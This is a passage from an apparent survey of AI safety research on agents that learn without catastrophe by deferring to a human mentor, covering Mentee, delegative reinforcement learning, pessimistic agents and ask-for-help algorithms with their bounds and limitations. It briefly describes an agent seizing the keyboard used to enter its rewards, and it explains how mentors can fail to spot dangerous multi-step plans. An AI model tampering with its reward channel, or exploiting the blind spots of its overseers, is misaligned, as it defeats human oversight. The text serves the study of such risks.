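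An agent can also stop exploring because it no longer expects exploration to increase its reward. AIXI is an idealised agent that maximises its expected reward over all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a choice between an action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and one that gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a 50 per cent probability to the reward of 1 never arriving, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying. It stops too late to prevent harm from its early experiments, which it makes without any help.

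### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues therefore set the lower goal of doing at least as well as a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. At each step it either takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs or lets the mentor choose. It keeps one set of weights for models of the environment and another for models of the mentor's policy.

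How often Mentee defers depends on how much it expects to learn. Let G(m, k) be the change in its weights that, k steps ago, it expected from watching the mentor for m steps. The probability of deferring is

Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{1, (η/m) G(m, k)},

where m runs over all whole numbers from 1, k runs from 0 to m − 1, and η sets how readily the agent defers. The fractions add up to 1, so the total is always a valid probability. Counting expectations from earlier steps keeps the probability up for a while, which gives the mentor a chance to finish a demonstration that is informative only at the end.

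If the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among Mentee's models, then in the long run its probability of deferring falls to zero and its policy becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's. The probability falls to zero because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty and so can learn only a finite amount. Once Mentee has little left to learn from the mentor, it can predict how much the mentor's policy would earn, and it would switch to that policy if its own earned less.

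Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid with hidden reward dispensers and traps that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and more than three agents with optimality guarantees, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of steps. The test was favourable because Mentee modelled the mentor as moving at random among some of the four directions in each cell, which is exactly what the mentor did.

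Mentee's protection has a large gap, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor, but it can still destroy itself while pursuing reward. If it assigns a 90 per cent probability to a shortcut yielding high reward and 10 per cent to the shortcut ending at a cliff, it may take the shortcut. The performance theorem does not rule this out, because it compares Mentee's reward with what the mentor could obtain from Mentee's present situation, and at the bottom of the cliff the mentor couldn't obtain any reward either.

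### Delegating whatever might be a trap

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, measures regret from the first step, so an agent that falls into a trap accumulates regret at every later step. The agent has one extra action, delegation, which lets an advisor (here, the mentor) choose the action for the current step. The agent then observes the mentor's action and the resulting state.

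The mentor has to meet two conditions in every state:

- The mentor never takes an action that lowers the best reward achievable in the long run, which is how Kosoy defines entering a trap.
- The mentor takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability greater than some ε.

A mentor who takes the best action only one time in ten can meet both conditions. Handing over every step to such a mentor would be safe but would earn little reward, so the agent has to learn to do better. The first condition is harder to meet because it rules out even rare mistakes, and no human driver or surgeon strictly satisfies it.

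The agent starts with N hypotheses, each of which describes how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. At the start of each time interval, it picks a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It takes an action only if the mentor might take the same action under every hypothesis it still considers. Otherwise, it delegates to the mentor.

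Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between two roads, one of which leads to a trap. Under one hypothesis, the left road leads to the trap and the mentor always goes right. Under the second, the reverse is true. Neither road passes the check, so the agent delegates. The mentor goes right, which contradicts the second hypothesis, so the agent discards it and takes the right road by itself from then on.

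The agent discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η, so that remote possibilities do not keep it delegating forever. It can enter a trap only if it discards the true hypothesis, because until then it takes only actions that the real mentor might take. The chance that it ever discards the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1), averaged over the N hypotheses. With ten hypotheses and η = 0.001, this bound is 0.9 per cent.

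Kosoy proves that the regret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is less than

C [N⁶ ln N (1/ε + A)(t + 1)]^¼ (1 − γ)^¼,

where A is the number of actions, t measures how costly a mistake can be when it is not fatal, and C is a constant. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps over which the agent plans. If that number grows 10,000-fold, the bound falls to a tenth, while the typical number of delegations grows about tenfold. Delegations therefore become an ever smaller share of all steps.

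The bound shows that learning without falling into traps is possible, but it is far too loose to plan with. If C is only 1 and there are ten hypotheses, four actions, an ε of 0.1 and a t of 10, the agent would have to plan over about 3.5 trillion steps before the bound dropped to a tenth of the maximum regret. Doubling the number of hypotheses to 20 makes the required period about 83 times as long. A real agent might do much better than this worst case.

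The analysis covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. A robot with a camera almost never receives the same image twice, so it would need some other way to apply what it has learned from the mentor to new images. The designer also has to choose γ in advance and set η and the interval length to suit it.

In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (2019), Maillard and colleagues instead let the learner specify a policy and request a record of what happens when that policy runs. For a large class of environments with traps, they prove that what they call active regret grows at most in proportion to √T over T steps, while the number of recorded steps the learner requests grows in proportion to log T. If T rises from 10,000 to a million, √T grows tenfold and log T by half. For a similar increase in planning length, Kosoy's bounds grow 32-fold for total regret and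 about threefold for delegations, though the two measures of regret are not directly comparable.

The help is also harder to provide safely. Kosoy's mentor chooses the action and can avoid the trap, but a learner that doesn't know about the trap may specify a policy that leads into it. Requests to follow a policy the learner specifies suit a simulator or an expendable copy of a machine. Maillard and colleagues tested their algorithm in small grid worlds.

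### Planning for the worst plausible model

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) closes the gap in Mentee's protection by changing how the agent acts when it is on its own. It also replaces Kosoy's finite list of hypotheses with a set of models that can be infinite, as long as the models can be numbered one by one. Each model may depend on the whole history.

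The agent ranks its models by weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a share β of its total belief. Call this set M. The agent then chooses the policy π that achieves

max over π of [min over ν in M of V(π, ν)],

where V(π, ν) is the value of policy π if model ν is true, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In other words, it judges every policy by the least favourable model in M and picks the policy that does best by that standard. A higher β brings in less likely models and makes the agent more cautious.

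Such an agent would tend to stick with what it knows, so it needs a mentor to show it anything new. At each step it draws one model of the mentor and one model of the world at random, according to their weights, and calculates the value X of behaving like that mentor in that world. It compares X with Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy, after adding a random positive number Z. The agent defers if

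X > Y + Z or Y = 0.

Z must sometimes be close to zero so that even a small advantage for the mentor occasionally leads to a query. It must also sometimes exceed 1 so that X alone never makes a query certain. The condition Y = 0 covers the case in which every available policy might end in disaster.

The following example has three models, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and two possible actions.

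| | Model A (0.6) | Model B (0.3) | Model C (0.1) | Worst case, β = 0.8 | Worst case, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel action | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Familiar action | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With β = 0.8, the agent considers only A and B, whose weights add up to 0.9, and takes the novel action. With β = 0.95, it must also include C, so it takes the familiar action. An agent that maximised expected reward would rate the novel action at 0.81 and take it, despite a 10 per cent chance that C is right.

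Suppose that following the sampled mentor model has a value of 0.7 in the sampled world, and that Z is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. The agent with β = 0.95 has a worst-case value of 0.5, so it defers if Z is less than 0.2, which happens with probability 0.1. The agent with β = 0.8 expects 0.9, which is more than 0.7, so it does not defer. If the familiar action's value had also been 0 under C, the agent with β = 0.95 would have deferred every time.

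The mentor's choice then determines whether the agent will later take the novel action on its own. If the mentor takes the novel action and receives a reward to which C assigned zero probability, C's weight drops to zero and the action's worst case becomes 0.9, so even the cautious agent will now take it without help. If the mentor takes the familiar action, for which all three models make the same prediction, the weights don't change and the agent continues to avoid the novel action.

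### Performance and deferral in the long run

Cohen and Hutter prove in two corollaries that, in the long run, the value of the agent's own policy is at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor falls to zero. This holds for every β between 0 and 1, however cautious that makes the agent. They assume that the real rewards never fall below some small positive number, which ensures that the condition Y = 0 arises only finitely often.

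Neither result specifies how long convergence takes. For instance, a deferral probability of 1/√n at step n falls to zero, but it still produces about 2,000 queries in the first million steps, and the total grows without limit. As with Mentee, the comparison with the mentor starts from whatever situation the agent is already in, so protection against traps requires a separate theorem.

The agent can do better than its mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 and tails 0.5, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a 99 per cent pessimistic agent with a human mentor could exploit any pattern that the evidence supports with more than 99 per cent confidence, and they expect that people overlook many such patterns. This argument is informal, and they did not test it.

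### The theorem on unprecedented events

The safety theorem applies to any event E that has not happened yet. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the one to make E happen for the first time. This holds even if nobody has told the agent what E is or thought of E at all.

The proof uses an imaginary model, the warning model for E, which matches the true environment until E happens and predicts zero reward from then on. Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no observation can count against one more than the other. As long as the warning model is in the set M, any policy that would immediately cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either prefers another policy or, if all of them have a worst-case value of zero, lets the mentor decide.

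The warning model could drop out of M if a run of misleading observations lowered its weight. By a standard result on probabilities, the chance that the weight of the true model ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. The warning model's weight falls in step with it, and it remains in M while that weight is above 1 − β. If w is its starting weight, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is therefore at most

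(1 − β)/w.

Suppose that in the example A is the true model and C is the warning model. C starts with a weight of 0.1, so β = 0.95 gives a bound of 0.05/0.1, or 50 per cent. That value of β was enough to make the agent refuse the novel action on the first day, but it is too low to protect against it over the agent's lifetime. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent would require β = 0.999.

An agent that considers enough models to include the real world has to give most of them very little weight. If the warning model starts with a weight of one in a million, the same 1 per cent bound requires a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could first act alone for a long time, which would give the true model, and with it the warning model, much more weight before the agent takes over. Even so, the theorem only guarantees that some β is high enough. Designers can't use it to find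 that β, because they can't calculate the weight of a warning model for a danger that nobody has imagined.

The theorem covers dangers that the real reward function doesn't penalise or even rewards, such as the deaths in Road Runner that increase the agent's reward. A warning model predicts zero reward after the first death, regardless of the reward the game actually gives, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent that had never died would not try dying.

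Cohen and Hutter apply similar reasoning to an agent that might seize the keyboard on which people enter its rewards. In one of the agent's models, the reward is whatever number someone types. In another, it is how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent might gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which model is true. A pessimistic agent that takes both models seriously would judge that action by the operators' likely reaction. Cohen and Hutter offer this argument as a motivation for pessimism and don't claim that it is conclusive.

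An agent pessimistic enough to avoid every unprecedented accident of a given complexity may also avoid unprecedented good events, such as being the first to find a cure, because it judges new events only by the reward its models predict.

### Testing the assumptions

All three mentored agents need the true environment to be among their models. Cohen and Hutter call this assumption innocuous if the agent considers every environment that a program could simulate, but any agent that people could build would have to use a much smaller set. Pessimism protects an agent from dangers that it considers unlikely, but not from dangers that it cannot represent. For example, if none of a car's models includes black ice, they may disagree about traffic but all predict that the brakes will work, so even the most pessimistic one gives the car no reason to slow down. An ensemble has the same problem when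 all its members have learned that the coin is on the right.

The proofs also make heavy but unusual demands on the mentor. The mentor must act safely when asked but never has to spot a dangerous proposal, which Cohen and Hutter doubt that mentors can always do. However, the theorem covers only events that have not happened before, and it exempts the mentor's own actions. If the mentor once drives through a red light at night and nothing happens, the warning model for red lights has made a false prediction and loses all its weight. The agent may then run red lights whenever its other models predict that this will save time. Running a second red light counts as a separate event with its own warning model, but a mentor with bad habits will soon set that precedent too.

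A related result is that, as β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take approaches 0. If the mentor is a program with fixed rules, this excludes many actions. But a human mentor makes mistakes, so there may be hardly any action they have zero chance of taking, and the result then excludes almost nothing.

The exemption for the mentor's actions also covers more than it seems to. In the coin example, suppose an observer watches the choices and may at some point become 99 per cent sure that they favour heads. This would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice. Cohen and Hutter show that with the pessimistic agent it happens with probability 1, whatever the value of β. Yet if the set of models is rich enough, their safety theorem also applies to this event, so a very pessimistic agent will probably not make the choice that finally convinces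 the observer. Both can be true only if the agent brings the observer close to that threshold and the mentor, answering a query, happens to choose the last heads. Similarly, an agent on a building site might stack bricks higher and higher until the mentor innocently adds the one that brings them down. To rule this out, the mentor must act safely even in situations that no mentor would have created.

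The greatest practical obstacle is computation. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates their agent by going through every possible future up to a certain length. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a permitted error of 0.01, that length is 459 steps. Even with two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are more than 10⁴¹⁴ such futures, and the algorithm has to evaluate them under every model in M. Cohen and Hutter hope for tractable approximations but do not provide one for a powerful agent, and the theorem would not automatically hold for an approximation. The version of Mentee in the grid world planned only six steps ahead, using 1,200 sampled futures. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help* (2024) cites the amount of computation Bayesian inference needs in complex environments as a reason to assume instead that an action has similar effects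 in similar states. Plaut and colleagues obtain regret bounds by letting the agent transfer what it learns between such states.

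## Guarantees from similarity between situations

If a radiologist decides that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is safe to ignore, the same decision is probably right for a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place. Plaut and colleagues use this kind of inference in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Their agent measures how far its current situation is from those in which it has already seen the mentor act, and asks for help when the distance is too large, rather than calculating the probabilities of possible worlds. Their later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Both papers contain theorems and proofs but no experiments.

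### Why average safety is the wrong target

At each step t, the agent observes an input xₜ, such as an X-ray. It either chooses an action yₜ or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The agent's chance of getting through all T steps is therefore the product

μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T).

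The steps don't have to be independent, because each payoff already takes the agent's survival up to that point into account.

The average payoff can be high even when the product of the payoffs is low. An agent with a 99.99 per cent chance of staying safe at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of staying safe for 10,000 steps. To raise that to 99 per cent, it would have to lower the risk per step to about one in a million.

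Even if the average risk per step keeps falling, the chance of a catastrophe at some point in the run can rise. Suppose the average risk is one in 10,000 over a run of 10,000 steps, and one in 100,000 over a run of a million. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run drops from 37 per cent to 0.005 per cent, yet it is doing well by the usual standard in learning theory because its average regret is shrinking.

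Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as

log(mentor's product) − log(agent's product),

where both products use the inputs that the agent encounters. A regret of 0.01 means that the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 99 per cent of the mentor's. They require the total regret, and not only the average per step, to approach zero for longer and longer runs. The number of queries must also become an ever smaller share of all steps.

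The agent never observes the payoffs. For example, after a doctor ignores a spot, people may find out whether the patient was harmed, but not that the risk was 3 per cent. The agent therefore learns only from the mentor's answers, not from accidents or near misses. It also can't find out that some action is better than the mentor's.

Regret measures an agent's performance relative to the mentor's, so an agent with no regret can still be dangerous. If the mentor has a 0.9999 chance of staying safe at each step, both the mentor and an agent that matches the mentor perfectly have a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

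### Local generalization

The assumption that lets the agent apply one answer to another situation is called local generalization. If πᵐ is the mentor's policy, it requires that for all inputs x and x′,

|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and L is a constant. The left side compares two actions in the same situation x: the mentor's action for x, and the one the mentor would take in x′. If L is 0.2 per millimetre, treating a 3.1 mm spot as the mentor would treat a 3 mm one changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.02.

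The formula depends on how the designer represents a situation in numbers. If the danger jumps for any spot over 3 mm, size alone is a poor measure, and a better encoding would place the 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots far apart. Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent needs only the distance from the current input to the nearest relevant input in its memory, not the encoding itself or the value of L. They also prove that no algorithm can give their guarantee without some assumption of this kind, even if the mentor's policy is simple.

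### When rare questions are not enough

Theorem 4.1 shows that local generalization alone is not enough, even when the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and there are only two possible actions.

The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal sections, and a coin toss decides which action is right in each. The right action always has a payoff of 1. The wrong action's payoff is also 1 at the edges of a section but falls toward the middle as steeply as L allows. Since both actions are equally safe at every edge, the right action can switch from one section to the next without breaking local generalization. The agent therefore can't use an answer from one section to work out the right action in another.

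In a section where it has never asked, the agent has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time. The number of sections is hard to choose. With few sections, the agent could ask once in each and know everything, while with very many, each is so narrow that the payoff can dip only slightly, so wrong guesses do little damage. With a million steps, a million sections and L = 1, for example, the agent would still have an 88 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

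Plaut and colleagues choose a number in between, √(QT), where Q is the expected number of queries. For a million steps and 1,000 queries, this gives about 32,000 sections, so the agent has to guess in at least 97 per cent of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 2 per cent. With 100 million steps and 10,000 queries, the chance is about four in a million.

In general, the worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to

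L √(T/(Q + 1)).

If queries make up an ever smaller share of the steps, this number grows without limit. In the worst case, an agent that queries the mentor this rarely becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the runs get longer, even though the mentor in this construction never causes one.

The proof uses a different environment for each run length, with more sections for longer runs. If the environment and its number of sections were fixed, a patient agent would eventually ask the mentor in every section. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every possible mentor, but one may still be possible if the complexity of the mentor's policy is limited.

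### How complicated the mentor's policy may be

Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class, such as all policies that treat every spot above some cut-off size and ignore the rest. The agent knows the class but not the cut-off. The researchers use two standard measures of how hard a class is to learn.

The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. For cut-off rules it is 1, because a single spot can receive either action, but no cut-off leads a doctor to treat the smaller of two spots and ignore the larger. In the proof of Theorem 4.1, the class allows any combination of actions across the sections, so its VC dimension equals the number of sections and has no upper limit.

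The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on even the best learner by choosing each input after seeing the learner's earlier guesses. For cut-off rules it is infinite. Suppose the agent knows that the mentor ignores 2 mm spots and treats 4 mm ones. The opponent shows it a 3 mm spot and declares whatever it guesses to be wrong. This still leaves a gap in which the cut-off could lie, so the opponent can show a spot from the middle of that gap and repeat the process indefinitely. The dimension becomes finite if the cut-off has limited precision. If it can take only a million values, for example, the opponent can force only about 20 mistakes.

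The guarantee holds if the Littlestone dimension is finite. It also holds if only the VC dimension is finite, provided that the inputs are "smoothed". This means that the opponent chooses a probability distribution for the next input instead of the exact input, and no region may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed baseline, usually the uniform distribution. Suppose the baseline is uniform, σ is 0.1, and the agent has narrowed the cut-off down to 0.1 per cent of the range. The probability that the next input falls in the uncertain part is then at most 1 per cent.

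It is still an open question whether a finite VC dimension is enough in general against an opponent who can choose exact inputs. Plaut and colleagues show that it is enough for at least some classes with an infinite Littlestone dimension.

### Proposing an action and checking the distance

The algorithm combines a standard way to predict the mentor's actions with a test for unfamiliar inputs. It works as follows:

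1. Before the run, the program draws up a finite list of policies that closely approximates the whole class, and gives them equal weights.
2. At each step, the agent picks a policy at random according to the weights and looks up what it would do. This is the proposed action.
3. The agent searches its memory for the nearest input at which the mentor chose that same action. If the distance is greater than a limit ε, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the answer.
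4. If the distance is at most ε, it takes the proposed action.
5. With a small probability at every step, it also puts a routine question to the mentor and lowers the weight of each policy that would have acted differently.

The weighting method is called Hedge. In one version, a policy that wrongly predicts the mentor's answer to a routine question keeps 37 per cent of its weight. If two policies start with equal weights and only one predicts the answer correctly, that policy then has 73 per cent of the total weight and the other has 27 per cent.

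García and Fernández's agent also asked for help when it was too far from the states in its memory, but this algorithm compares a new input only with those where the mentor took the action the agent proposes. If the agent proposes to ignore a 3.05 mm spot, it needs a close case in which the mentor ignored a spot, and a 3.1 mm spot that the mentor treated does not count.

The weights limit how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and the distance test limits the harm from each disagreement. If the mentor took the proposed action at an input within ε of the current one, local generalization guarantees that taking it at the current input is at most Lε worse than following the mentor.

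In the later version, the agent carries out its own proposal on a familiar input even if it has just asked the mentor a routine question and the mentor disagrees. The proof still holds because the possible harm is small, but a real system should follow the mentor.

### Why both the risk and the share of questions shrink

For longer runs, the designer sets a smaller ε and a lower rate of routine questions. If n is the number of dimensions, meaning how many numbers describe a situation, Plaut and colleagues eventually choose

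ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where k is the expected number of routine questions. The table shows what this means for n = 1 if all constants and logarithms are left out.

| | 1 million steps | 100 million steps | 10 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance limit ε | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Routine questions | 32,000 | 1 million | 32 million |
| Questions about unfamiliar inputs | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
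| Questions as a share of all steps | 3.3% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Disagreements with the mentor | 32 | 100 | 320 |
| Extra risk from each | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Total extra risk | 3.2% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The agent disagrees with the mentor more often in longer runs, but each disagreement does less harm, so the total harm still falls. The number of questions about unfamiliar inputs stays manageable because about 1/ε stored answers are enough to cover a line of length 1.

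With the original settings in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the agent asks more questions to lower the risk. Over a million steps with n = 1, it asks about 100,000 questions and the extra risk is 1 per cent, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

Total risk is lower when the planned run is longer, but it does not fall as a run proceeds. An agent set up for 10 billion steps is stricter from its first step than one set up for a million, so the designer has to know the run's length, T, in advance. For an agent without an end date, Plaut and colleagues suggest the usual solution of restarting the algorithm with a horizon twice as long each time. That works for average regret, but the risks of the successive stages accumulate. If the first stage lasts 100 million steps and has a bound of 1 per cent, the bounds for all the stages add up to about 6 per cent. The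 designer would need a long first stage to keep this sum low.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent can avoid catastrophe without being useful, as a parked car does. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, the agent must also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor would if both started from the same state and acted separately. An agent that enters Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven therefore accumulates regret at every later step. The environment is a Markov decision process that may have infinitely many states, and nobody resets the agent.

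Plaut and colleagues reach this result through three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

They start with any learner that predicts the mentor's actions well when it sees the right answer after every guess. The first reduction shows such a learner only a random sample of k answers out of T. If it would make R(k) mistakes in k steps with full feedback, it makes at most

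(T/k) × R(k)

mistakes over the whole run. With 10,000 questions in a million steps, for example, five mistakes on the sampled steps correspond to about 500 in total.

This step assumes that the mentor's policy is in the class the agent considers. The best learner then makes a number of mistakes that is constant or grows only with log T. Without this assumption, the usual bound is around √T mistakes, which is too high if situations have two or more dimensions. In two dimensions, ε must be at least about 1/√T to keep the number of questions below T. If each of √T mistakes adds a risk of about 1/√T, the total risk doesn't shrink as T grows.

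The second reduction adds the distance test, which limits the extra risk from each mistake to Lε. It recovers the earlier result on avoiding catastrophe, but the new proof works for any suitable learner, not only Hedge.

The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. The agent never sees payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and the bound on its regret holds for all permitted payoff functions at once. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that represent the probability of moving into any particular set of states. An agent that does almost as well as the mentor for every such choice must also visit states with almost the same probabilities as the mentor.

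They then split the lost reward into two parts, the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor and the loss from taking worse actions in the states the agent reaches. If the total regret for avoiding catastrophe is at most R, the loss from worse states is at most R per step, or TR over the run, and the loss from worse actions is at most R in total. The agent therefore earns at most (T + 1)R less than the mentor. In the table's example with 100 million steps, R is 0.01, so the agent loses at most about a million units of reward, or 1 per cent of the maximum.

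Plaut and colleagues stress that avoiding catastrophe in a particular environment does not ensure a high reward there, as the parked car shows. The reduction works because the guarantee covers every permitted payoff function. If the mentor would drive to the hospital, some permitted payoff function treats staying parked as a catastrophe, so an agent that stays parked would violate the guarantee.

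As far as they know, this is the first proof that regret per step can approach zero in an environment with infinitely many states, irreversible errors and no resets. Kosoy, like Maillard and colleagues, assumed a finite number of states, so with enough time their agents could ask about every one. But Kosoy's agent can become better than its mentor, while the agent here is only guaranteed to match its mentor.

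### The cost of more dimensions

Theorem 10, the final result, gives the same main term for the lost reward and the number of questions:

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The exponent is always below 1, so both become a smaller share of T as T grows. But the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. The table again leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions n | Exponent | Questions in a million steps | Steps needed before questions fall to 1% |
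|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 21/22 | 530,000 | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 201/202 | 930,000 | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

A robot that acts ten times a second completes 10⁸ steps in about four months. It would never complete 10⁴⁴.

This is because the mentor's answers have to cover the space of situations. For every situation to be within about 0.1 of an answer, an agent needs around ten answers on a line, 100 in a square and 10 billion in ten dimensions. The theorem allows the space to be unbounded, but in n dimensions, part of its bound on the number of questions grows with the nth power of the greatest distance between states the agent visits. If a robot with ten-dimensional states doubles that distance, this part of the bound grows 1,024-fold.

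Irreversible errors don't seem to be what makes learning so slow, because Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite environments in which an agent can recover from every error. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start so that it doesn't have to ask questions across the entire space. Situations may also vary in fewer ways than their encoding allows. A robot in one corridor sees only a tiny fraction of all possible camera images, but this doesn't lower the exponent in the theorem.

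### What a real system would need

The agent needs a measure of distance that places dangerous situations far from safe ones. Ordinary distances between images don't do this. Suppose two camera images are 0.01 apart and differ only in whether a child is standing on the road. The mentor brakes if the child is there and drives on if not, and driving on would be fatal if the child is there. Local generalization then holds only if L is at least about 100, which makes the bound on the risk 100 times as large as with L = 1. With n = 1, the run would have to be 100 million times as long to bring the bound back down.

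The CoinRun experiments by Trinh and colleagues, who include Plaut, come closest to testing this requirement. The agent apparently did not represent the coin internally, so measuring distance between its internal representations could make two levels that required different actions look alike. Trinh and colleagues conclude that a rule for when to ask for help has to suit the way the agent was trained. Plaut and colleagues accept that their theory requires a perfect detector of unfamiliar states, which nobody has built.

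Some applications already have a measure of distance, though it may not be the right one. In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025), users send questions to an agent, which either guesses the right label from an expert's earlier answers or asks the expert. Each question is a point in a cube or on a sphere, and the points on a sphere usually come from text-embedding models. The questions come independently from one fixed distribution, whereas Plaut and colleagues allow the distribution to change in response to what the agent does. Either approach would struggle if nearby points needed different answers. For example, two questions about a drug might lie close together even though one mentions a dose ten times as high.

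The smoothness condition can also be hard to meet in a physical environment. If a robot in a 10-metre corridor can predict its next position to within a millimetre, or one ten-thousandth of the corridor, then 1/σ is 10,000 with a uniform baseline. The final bound on lost reward contains the sum d log T + 1/σ, where d is the VC dimension and T is the number of steps. For d = 1 and a million steps, the first term is only about 14, so 1/σ makes up almost all of the sum. In a fully predictable world with infinitely many states, the condition fails, and the main guarantee then requires a finite Littlestone dimension.

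The mentor has to follow one fixed policy, always giving the same answer in the same situation. People aren't this consistent, as Zhang and colleagues' test of operators showed, and two mentors who work in shifts may disagree. If no policy in the agent's class matches all the answers, the low bound on mistakes no longer applies. The algorithm also never deletes an answer. If a tired doctor once ignores a dangerous spot, the agent will treat "ignore" as a familiar action for every similar spot, and the distance test will no longer stop it from ignoring them.

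The mentor must also answer before the agent acts. This is realistic when a doctor reviews X-rays, because the patient can wait. But a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres in the two seconds a person takes to respond, and the agent driving it asks for help when the situation is new. Frequent questions make answering in time even harder. Over a million steps, which take about 28 hours at ten steps per second, the agent would ask a question roughly every three seconds in one dimension and five questions per second in ten dimensions.

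Finally, the list of policies can be too long for any computer. In the original algorithm, its length can reach (41/δ)^d, where d is the VC dimension of the policy class and δ sets how closely the list has to approximate the class. For a million steps with n = 1, δ is 0.0001. A class with a VC dimension of 1 needs up to 410,000 policies, and one with a VC dimension of 10 needs up to 10⁵⁶. Plaut and colleagues expect that existing techniques could avoid writing out the whole list, but they say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

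## What a human mentor fails to see or stop in time

Overrides, takeovers and human-trained Blockers all depend on a person noticing that the agent is about to cause a catastrophe and reacting in time. The Atari experiments made this easy, because the mentors knew which outcome to watch for and could slow the game down. In other settings, a mentor may see the danger without recognising it, react too late, or be looking at something else. The agent may also learn the wrong lesson even when the mentor steps in on time.

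### Dangers the mentor would never create

Cohen and Hutter object that a mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to a critical failure, even if the mentor could be trusted never to cause that failure by accident. Some failures require such an unusual combination of steps that a person doing the task normally would never carry it out.

Suppose a disaster requires one particular sequence of twelve actions, with four options at each step. There are about 16.8 million possible sequences, so a mentor is very unlikely to produce the fatal one by accident. An agent that searches for reward may well find it if it earns a high reward. For example, a robot might rearrange a chemical store to shorten its own routes and, over twelve moves, bring a solvent next to an oxidiser. A storekeeper who follows the usual plan would never put them together, but someone watching the robot would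 see each move as just one container going to an empty shelf.

Vetoing therefore takes more knowledge than acting, because a mentor who vetoes has to judge every sequence of actions the agent might devise, while a mentor who acts needs to know only one safe action in each situation. This is compatible with Saunders's point that checking an action is often easier than specifying the best one, since a mentor who acts doesn't need the best action, and checking is easy only when a person can foresee the consequences.

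The simplest way to use this difference is to let the agent take only actions it has seen the mentor take in the same state. Cohen and Hutter think this may be enough for a weak agent in a simple environment. In a complex environment, the same state rarely recurs, and if the environment changes over time, an action that was once safe may become unsafe. Their pessimistic agent relies on its own worst-case predictions rather than human judgement, so it can protect even against catastrophes that people would recognise only long afterwards.

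However, the agent's models now have to detect the danger in the mentor's place. In the theorem, an event is a set of histories of actions, observations and rewards. The models must be able to compute, within limits on time and memory, whether the current history belongs to that set. If the danger in the chemical store depends on a reaction too complex to compute within those limits, the guarantee doesn't cover it. Raising the limits adds models to an agent that is already impossible to run.

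The reply also fails if the mentor innocently completes what the agent began, as with the stacked bricks. For example, a storekeeper tidying up might close the last gap between the two chemicals.

Agents that ask for help only when unsure benefit even less. If such an agent is confident about all twelve steps, the mentor neither checks nor chooses any of them.

### How long people take to react

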